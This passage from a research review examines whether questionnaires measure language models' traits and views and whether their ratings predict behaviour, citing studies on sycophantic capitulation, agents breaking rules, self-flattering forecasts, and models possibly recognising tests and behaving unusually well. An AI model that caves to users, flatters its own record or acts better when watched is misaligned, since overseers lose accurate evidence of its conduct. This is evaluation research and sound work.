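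This problem was not visible in the total scores. People who scored higher on honesty and humility scored lower on the dark traits (correlations from −0.33 to −0.57). GPT-4 showed the same pattern more weakly, at −0.22 to −0.24, and an earlier researcher might have reported this as evidence of validity. GPT-3.5's correlations had the wrong sign, at about 0.41. People's answers did not fit the expected HEXACO structure well either (0.75 on the same index of fit), but an exploratory analysis of their answers grouped most items sensibly.

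These findings and those of Serapio-García and colleagues are partly compatible, because two total scores can correlate as expected even if their items do not form the intended groups. The studies also tested mostly different models and defined a respondent differently.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism towards Black people and moral values, with items such as "Women are too easily offended." These attitudes are closer to contested claims than personality is. They checked both reliability and validity on the same models, which few earlier studies had done.

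Reliability was moderate. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers no more often than 150 Americans did. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced reliability more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test after the reversal.

The models' scores correlated roughly as people's do. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on authority scored higher on "benevolent" sexism, the idea that women need men's protection (0.43). Those that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). However, none of these three correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, which with 17 models requires a correlation of about 0.48 in either direction.

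Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with how the models behaved. They counted gender-stereotyped words in reference letters, compared the neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white users, and had GPT-4o judge the moral values in the models' advice. The correlations with test scores were either weakly positive or negative. On sexism and racism, models with better test scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity.

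One task per attitude is a narrow test of behaviour, and some of the tasks may also measure other things. Larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but gave more unequal housing advice, perhaps because they contain more information about who lives in which neighbourhood. Even so, a landlord who chose a website chatbot by its racism score could have picked one of the models that gave the most unequal advice.

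### Who counts as the respondent

Jung and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because both need a sample of individuals, and it is unclear what a sample of language models would be. A researcher can treat each model, each run of one model, or each character that the model plays as a respondent, and this choice can change the result completely.

Take an invented questionnaire with ten items, five of them reverse-keyed, where chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every rating.

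| Respondents | What differs between them | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 400 runs of one model | Only chance | 0 |
| 400 characters played by one model | The trait (standard deviation 1) | 0.98 |
| 50 models | The trait (0.2) and a tendency towards yes or no (0.5) | 0.19 |

The first row does not mean that the model is unreliable. If it gave identical answers in all 400 runs, it would be perfectly consistent, but alpha would be undefined because the total score would have no variance. In the third row, wording all ten items in the same direction would raise alpha to 0.92 without making the questionnaire better at detecting the trait.

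The published results differ in much the same way. On the IPIP-NEO, Serapio-García and colleagues found very high alphas across characters, while Meyer and colleagues found that, across models, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale outweighed the traits. Peereboom and colleagues looked for factors across runs. They acknowledge that this makes sense only if a model resembles a population, because we would not expect a single person who filled in the HEXACO 400 times to produce its six factors either.

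Whether to compare runs, characters or models depends on what the researcher wants to know. Runs show how precise one model's rating is, and characters show how well a model can imitate the differences between people. A researcher who wants to rank models by their views needs to compare models, since the test has to distinguish between them. But models are not independent in the way people in a survey are. The 2025 paper by Sühr and colleagues mentions a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many built on the same few pre-trained models. Fifty models could therefore provide much less information than 50 people would.

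### Adding validity scales

Some questionnaires contain validity scales to detect careless or dishonest respondents. The MMPI-2, a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements, checks among other things whether someone says "true" to nearly everything or contradicts themselves on similar items. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the test to models playing 100 characters. They excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" 96% of the time. Models that scored above the human cut-off for inconsistency also had untrustworthy alphas, while most of the others had alphas around 0.8.

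The validity scales detected some unusable data. Vasiliuk and colleagues go further and conclude that the MMPI-2 is a valid personality test for language models. Their main evidence is that descriptions such as "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities" moved the matching score (here, depression) in the expected direction at least 95% of the time in large instruction-tuned models. This shows only that the models understood the description and the items.

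Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, designed validity scales for models. Twenty models answered 524 test questions, then said whether they wanted to keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Cacioli used six indices to detect patterns such as keeping nearly every wrong answer, and classified four models as invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. In the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right averaged 0.18. In the four invalid models it averaged −0.20, mostly because of DeepSeek-R1 (−0.80).

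This method would need major changes before it could screen agreement ratings. Four of the six indices require knowing which answers are correct, and contested claims have no agreed correct answers. A fifth counts how often a model withdraws answers that nearly all the others keep, but disagreeing with other models on a contested claim isn't a fault. Only the sixth, which detects a model giving the same response nearly every time, could be used unchanged. A researcher could add pairs of opposite claims and a few claims that any attentive respondent would accept, such as "Cities should have clean drinking water".

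Such a screen would catch only severe problems. A simulated respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random passed Cacioli's classification. A model that consistently gives flattering answers would probably pass too, since it contradicts itself no more than an honest one does.

### Writing tests for AI from scratch

Sühr and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and write new ones based on how models actually differ. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and some other traits might make sense only for models. Researchers would also have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training and test it again.

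Sühr and colleagues admit that several basic problems are unsolved, including what counts as a respondent and what a representative sample of models would be. Models also change so fast that a calibrated test could be out of date before anyone used it. Better items may not be enough either, since those that Contreras wrote for chatbots still predicted little of the models' behaviour.

There is less reason to write new items for models when measuring views on contested claims than when measuring personality. Meyer and colleagues point out that "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body or a will of one's own. A model needs neither to take a position on "Cities should ban private cars", which it can support or oppose in an essay as well as in a rating. Adding up ratings of many claims carries a greater risk, because a score on a left-right axis rests on the assumption that views on cars,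 taxes and trade go together in models as they do in the people the axis was made for. Researchers can test this assumption across models, using equal numbers of claims worded in each direction. If they haven't, reporting each claim separately is safer.

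## Whether ratings predict how a model behaves

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour measured separately. A council that reads about a rating of 6.3 for the car ban probably cares less about the number than about what the model will do when a town planner asks for a traffic scheme. Models' ratings of their own general traits predict their behaviour poorly. Their preferences between specific things predict it much better, provided that the behaviour closely resembles the question.

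### Attitudes and behaviour in people

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90% of the 128 that replied said no.

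LaPiere's 1934 paper became the standard example of a gap between attitudes and behaviour, but its comparison of replies to a letter with how staff treated guests was a little unfair. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff had met two polite, well-dressed people travelling with a white professor.

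Later researchers found a modest link between attitudes and behaviour. Allan Wicker's 1969 review concluded that the correlation was rarely above 0.30, and Stephen Kraus's 1995 analysis of 88 studies put the average at 0.38. The link is stronger when the attitude is as specific as the behaviour. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, whether women used the pill in the two years after they were surveyed had a correlation of 0.08 with their attitude to birth control in general and 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill during those two years.

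A general attitude can still predict behaviour well if the researcher counts many acts instead of one. In 1976 Russell Weigel and Lee Newman measured residents' concern for the environment, then gave them chances to sign petitions, collect litter and recycle. Concern had an average correlation of 0.29 with single acts but 0.62 with an index of all 14. The reason is the same as for questionnaires with many items: the incidental causes of each act partly cancel. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each act, and the acts have a correlation of *c* with one another, its correlation with the sum of *n* acts is

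*r* · √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)).

With *r* = 0.29 and *n* = 14, this gives 0.62 if *c* is about 0.16.

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between a model's ratings and its behavior would be a respectable result. A fair test should also compare a general rating with many replies, or a specific rating with a specific act.

### Self-ratings against 2,500 replies

Contreras compared models' ratings of general statements with their replies to users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers rated 300 items about chatbot behaviour, 30 times each, and factor analysis grouped 100 of the items into five reliable traits. The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A group of 151 people then rated a sample of 300 of these 2,500 replies on the same five traits, giving a median of 37 ratings per model.

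| Trait | Correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings | Reliability of people's ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference (withholding judgement) | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness (caution, refusing) | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity (unrequested additions) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

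The average correlation between models' ratings and their behavior was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Even the upper end of this interval is well below the correlation usually found in people.

The last column estimates what the correlation would have been with perfectly reliable measurement. It divides the observed correlation by the highest correlation to expect, which is the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities. The models' self-ratings were almost perfectly repeatable, so this ceiling depends almost entirely on the reliability of the people's ratings. For verbosity, the ceiling is √0.31, or about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of that.

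Dividing by the ceiling also magnifies random error. Before the correction, the confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing the upper limit by 0.56 gives 1.25, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Verbosity may be a real exception, but 25 models are too few to be sure. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

The result for guardedness is more informative because people's ratings of this trait were the most reliable of the five, with a ceiling of about 0.79. Unreliable ratings therefore cannot explain the lack of a positive correlation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

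Word counts, which require no human judgement, gave a similar result. Self-rated verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the length of a model's replies. Model judges may be a less reliable check. Self-rated responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with their scores, compared with 0.18 with people's scores. This difference comes from one test among several and could be chance, but a researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the self-ratings were valid.

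Some of the gap between ratings and behavior appears within the questionnaire itself, which contained both statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, even when the items concerned the same tendency (average correlation −0.07). Ratings that don't predict multiple-choice answers in the same questionnaire are unlikely to predict how a model behaves in conversation.

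### Cautious ratings and impulsive advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google tested whether a model's agreement ratings predict the advice it gives (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). They started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that they could reword as general advice. For example, they turned a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset into a recommendation that people should do this.

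A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one action that followed the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 passed. The researchers called the method STAR and used it on 25 models. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times in free text, and a model judge recorded which action each reply recommended. The judge's decisions matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked.

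The models also rated their agreement with the 155 statements from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these ratings with the advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed. They left out the other dilemmas because a sensible adviser may depart from a general rule when one action is clearly right, which would not make the rating wrong.

All 25 models scored below 4 on impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In one extreme example, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking at once, but the human annotators all preferred to wait. Because they were unanimous, this example was not part of the comparison above.

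Low ratings for impulsiveness do not conflict much with impulsive advice, because the midpoints of the two measures mean different things. The dilemmas were hard cases with a plausible argument on each side, so someone who believes in thinking before acting could still recommend quick action in slightly more than half of them. A more serious problem is that models that rated themselves higher on a trait did not reliably give more advice in line with it. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less advice that followed it.

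Random variation in the advice explains little of this. Even when people were evenly divided, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its answers on average. But different models also tended to recommend the same action, and agreement among ten models from different families never fell below 83%, however divided people were. If models give nearly the same advice, there is little variation in advice to predict from their ratings.

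The prompt also required a single recommendation in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise said both options were possible. The results therefore apply to how models respond when a user insists on a clear answer.

### Self-knowledge and knowledge of AI assistants

A general rating may fail to predict behaviour because behaviour depends on the details of the situation. To rule out this explanation, Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models for specific forecasts of their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected. The model then forecast these rates. A high correlation between the forecast and measured rates across subjects would mean that the model could predict in which subjects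 it was most likely to give in.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
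| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last three rows are a reason to doubt that 0.24 reflects even modest self-knowledge. If nearly all assistants give in more often on moral philosophy than on arithmetic, a model that forecasts 40% for philosophy and 5% for arithmetic will be roughly right about itself, but so would anyone who knows how assistants usually behave. The question about AI agents in general measures this shared knowledge, which could account for all of the accuracy here, since the small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 may be chance.

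The comparison is informative only if there is something specific to know about the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is as

1 − (*p*/*c*)²,

where *p* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The actual figure was only about 4% for which exam subjects a model finds hard, but as much as 97% in tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies. A model that fails to describe itself in the second kind of test has missed something real. On the other hand, it saw only the opening of each agent task, so it also had to guess how a long interaction would go.

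The researchers did not detect any advantage for more capable models over smaller ones in forecasting their own behaviour, but they could not rule out a small one. Further training on records of their own behaviour helped models predict it, but only in the form used in training. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved beforehand.

### Other comparisons of ratings and behaviour

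*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) makes the closest comparison between agreement ratings and choices of action. The study asked models how much they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. The models then chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, drawn from a collection of 14,784 actions. In one case, a model disagreed with social power at work in India but chose to make its team's decisions and enforce its timelines.

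In Shen and colleagues' study, the value a model stated and the action it chose conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, though the researchers call this gap substantial. If 70% to 80% of both sets of answers favour the value, as they report for the answers overall, two unrelated sets would conflict 32% to 42% of the time. Their main measure, the F1 score, makes the match between values and actions look worse because it focuses on the rarer "disagree" answers. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 0.3 for random answers. Most of these models therefore did better than chance, perhaps because choosing a ready-made action is similar to answering a questionnaire.

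Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply in the *Value Portrait* collection, and scored the models' values and personality from these probabilities. Rankings of a model's values or traits from two questionnaires on the same subject were similar, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. The correlations between questionnaire scores and scores based on reply probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31.

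Some of this gap may come from the replies, because many of their labels in the original collection could be due to chance. Small changes in scores can also reorder a ranking of only five personality traits, and the correlations for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. But the same replies worked better for people. Song and colleagues tested the labels on people whose answers had not been used to set them, and these people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking. The replies therefore reflect at least some of what the questionnaires measure in people.

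Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, built 3,200 scenarios for 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organising one's work or taking financial risks. They converted models' questionnaire scores and scenario choices to percentages and found that the two differed by 22.7 points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, and models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices showed. STAR found the opposite for impulsiveness, so researchers can't correct the ratings by assuming that models always understate it.

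Measuring the gap in percentage points also assumes that a model scoring 60% on a questionnaire should choose that behaviour 60% of the time, which nobody has shown. The differences between settings are easier to interpret. Models chose consistently within one kind of setting, but their choices differed depending on whether they were speaking for themselves, advising a user or carrying out a task. For a typical pattern, a model's highest and lowest results across the four settings were 23.4 points apart. Even a rating that exactly matched a model's behaviour in one setting could therefore be well off in another.

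*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chat models' personality self-ratings with their behavior in tasks such as a gambling game and a test of whether the model gave in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people suggests, which is about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in.

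The small models did worse than the large ones. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction 82% of the time and GPT-4o 68%, but only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. The researchers also analysed each model separately, using differences between prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A model with a stable personality would differ little between runs, so there would be little variation for its ratings to predict.

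### Where stated preferences predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of stated preferences comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. The resulting rankings closely matched the models' direct rankings of 36 of the recipients, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then tested, in separate conversations, whether these preferences affected what the models did.

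| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on a preferred recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on a reading test with a prize for the recipient | 0.64, 0.55, −0.24, and no clear link in two models |
| Success at complex agent tasks | No detectable link |

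Ratings predict behaviour less well the further the behaviour is from the original question. Asking which recipient a user should support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also called the decision subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preference. The refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody had asked the model to treat the recipients differently. On the reading test, the differences in accuracy were small even where the correlation was high.

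These results lack the control that Blandfort and Pawar consider necessary. If most assistants prefer the same recipients, another model's ranking might predict a model's advice as well as its own ranking does. That would matter to someone comparing two models, but not to a charity that wants to know what advice users will get.

Agent tasks may show some of these effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at an agent task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. This would support the use of ratings only if the models persisted longer for recipients they had said they preferred. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models' preference rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. A preference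 can therefore be very consistent across choices and still have little influence on other behaviour.

Betley and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuned models could describe the behaviour they had learned, even though they had never been trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with other models. They trained one to prefer risky bets and another to write insecure code. Their test questions included ratings from 0 to 100, such as how secure the model's code was. With the smallest amount of added training they tried, all of the risk-taking model's answers and 85% of the insecure-code model's answers reflected the new behaviour.

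In this case, a change in the behaviour changed how the model described it, which is what Borsboom and colleagues require of a valid measurement. But the training had given each model one strong and unusual tendency, whereas two ordinary assistants differ much less, and in many small ways. The effect was also specific to the subject. When the researchers took the internal change that made a model describe itself as a risk-taker and applied it to questions about code, only about a fifth of the answers described the code as insecure.

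Training can also directly improve a model's forecasts of its own behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict features of their own responses did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar point out that it is easier for a model to predict its response to a single prompt than to estimate how often it does something across many situations. A model may be able to work out what it would say next without any record of how it usually behaves.

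Blandfort and Pawar list several other studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour, but some of these measured choices instead of ratings. Tim's value rankings, which predicted behaviour in longer conversations better than chance, came from answers to dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues (2025) also inferred priorities from dilemmas, and according to Slama and colleagues, these priorities were related to results on a separate safety test. Mazeika and colleagues used pairwise choices. These studies are evidence that models have consistent tendencies, but they do not show that ratings from 1 to 9 would reveal them.

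Question format can also affect whether a model's preferences appear to match its behaviour. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the format.

The successes have much in common with the human studies. Preferences predicted behaviour best when both concerned the same thing, as attitudes to using the pill did in the human studies. They also predicted well when the differences to be predicted were large, either between recipients of a donation or between a model before and after training. The failures mostly involved broad traits or small differences between assistants. Specific questions were not always enough, because the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study saw the exact test items and still predicted their own behaviour poorly. Stating a preference may be easier for a model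 than forecasting how often it will misbehave.

### Explanations of the gap

Contreras attributes the gap to the way post-training teaches a model to present itself. Some of the other evidence fits this. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items often make it obvious what they measure, and that models answered less consistently when the items were disguised. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in direct tests of preference than in strategic games. But training models to make a good impression would not explain why those tested by Liu and colleagues overstated how rashly they act when upset.

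The idea that models describe themselves using generic knowledge of AI assistants has the most direct support, because accuracy did not fall when Blandfort and Pawar changed only whom the question was about. This explains why a model cannot tell in what ways it is unusual, but not why different models reliably describe themselves differently. Those differences may come from the manner each company trains into its assistant.

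Self-flattery has a measurable but limited effect on models' forecasts of their own behaviour. On six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models' forecasts for themselves were 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general, on a scale where 1 means always. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast would not change the correlation between forecasts and behaviour. Self-flattery removes the correlation only when it makes all the forecasts the same. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, forecast that it would never give in to an objecting user in any subject, so its forecasts had no variation to compare with its behaviour.

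A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Recognising only the questionnaire would widen the gap between its ratings and its behaviour, but if it also recognises the behavioural test and behaves unusually well, the gap will look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Several leading models behaved so consistently well in the agent evaluations that there was little variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot tell from their controls whether these models had recognised the tests.

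The last explanation is that behaviour depends on the situation, as Liu and colleagues found when models moved from giving advice to carrying out tasks. If so, a single rating could not be accurate in every situation, even if the model described itself honestly. This probably explains much of why broad trait scores fail to predict behaviour, but it cannot explain all of it, because models also made poor forecasts for situations that the researchers had described to them in detail.

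### How far the results apply to contested claims

Most of these studies asked models about their own traits or conduct. Answering such questions accurately takes self-knowledge, which a model doesn't need to agree that cities should ban private cars. So the poor forecasts in Blandfort and Pawar's study are only indirect evidence that ratings of contested claims predict behavior poorly. It is still unclear whether the position a model endorses on such a claim affects its work when nobody asks for its opinion.

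STAR comes closer to answering this, because its reworded statements were about what people should do, and the ratings still predicted the advice poorly. The sexism and racism scores that Jung and colleagues collected, which also concerned contested attitudes, were weakly or negatively linked to behaviour. Both studies, however, compared a general principle with particular cases. A model can favour thinking before acting and still make exceptions, but a model that supports a car ban can less easily make one when a user asks whether their city should ban cars.

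The donation results suggest that the rating of 6.3 would be a reasonable guide to the model's answer if the town planner asked directly about a ban. It would be a worse guide to the traffic scheme the model would draft if the planner never mentioned a ban. It may not show which of two models would draft the scheme with fewer cars, since ratings have been worst at predicting differences between models.

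None of these studies tested that last case. A researcher could test it by collecting ratings of many contested claims from several dozen models, then giving the same models tasks that depend on the claims without mentioning them. The baseline for each model would be the average rating from the other models. If a model's own ratings predicted its behavior on the tasks no better than this average did, the ratings would help little in choosing between models, even if assistants as a group acted on the positions they endorsed.
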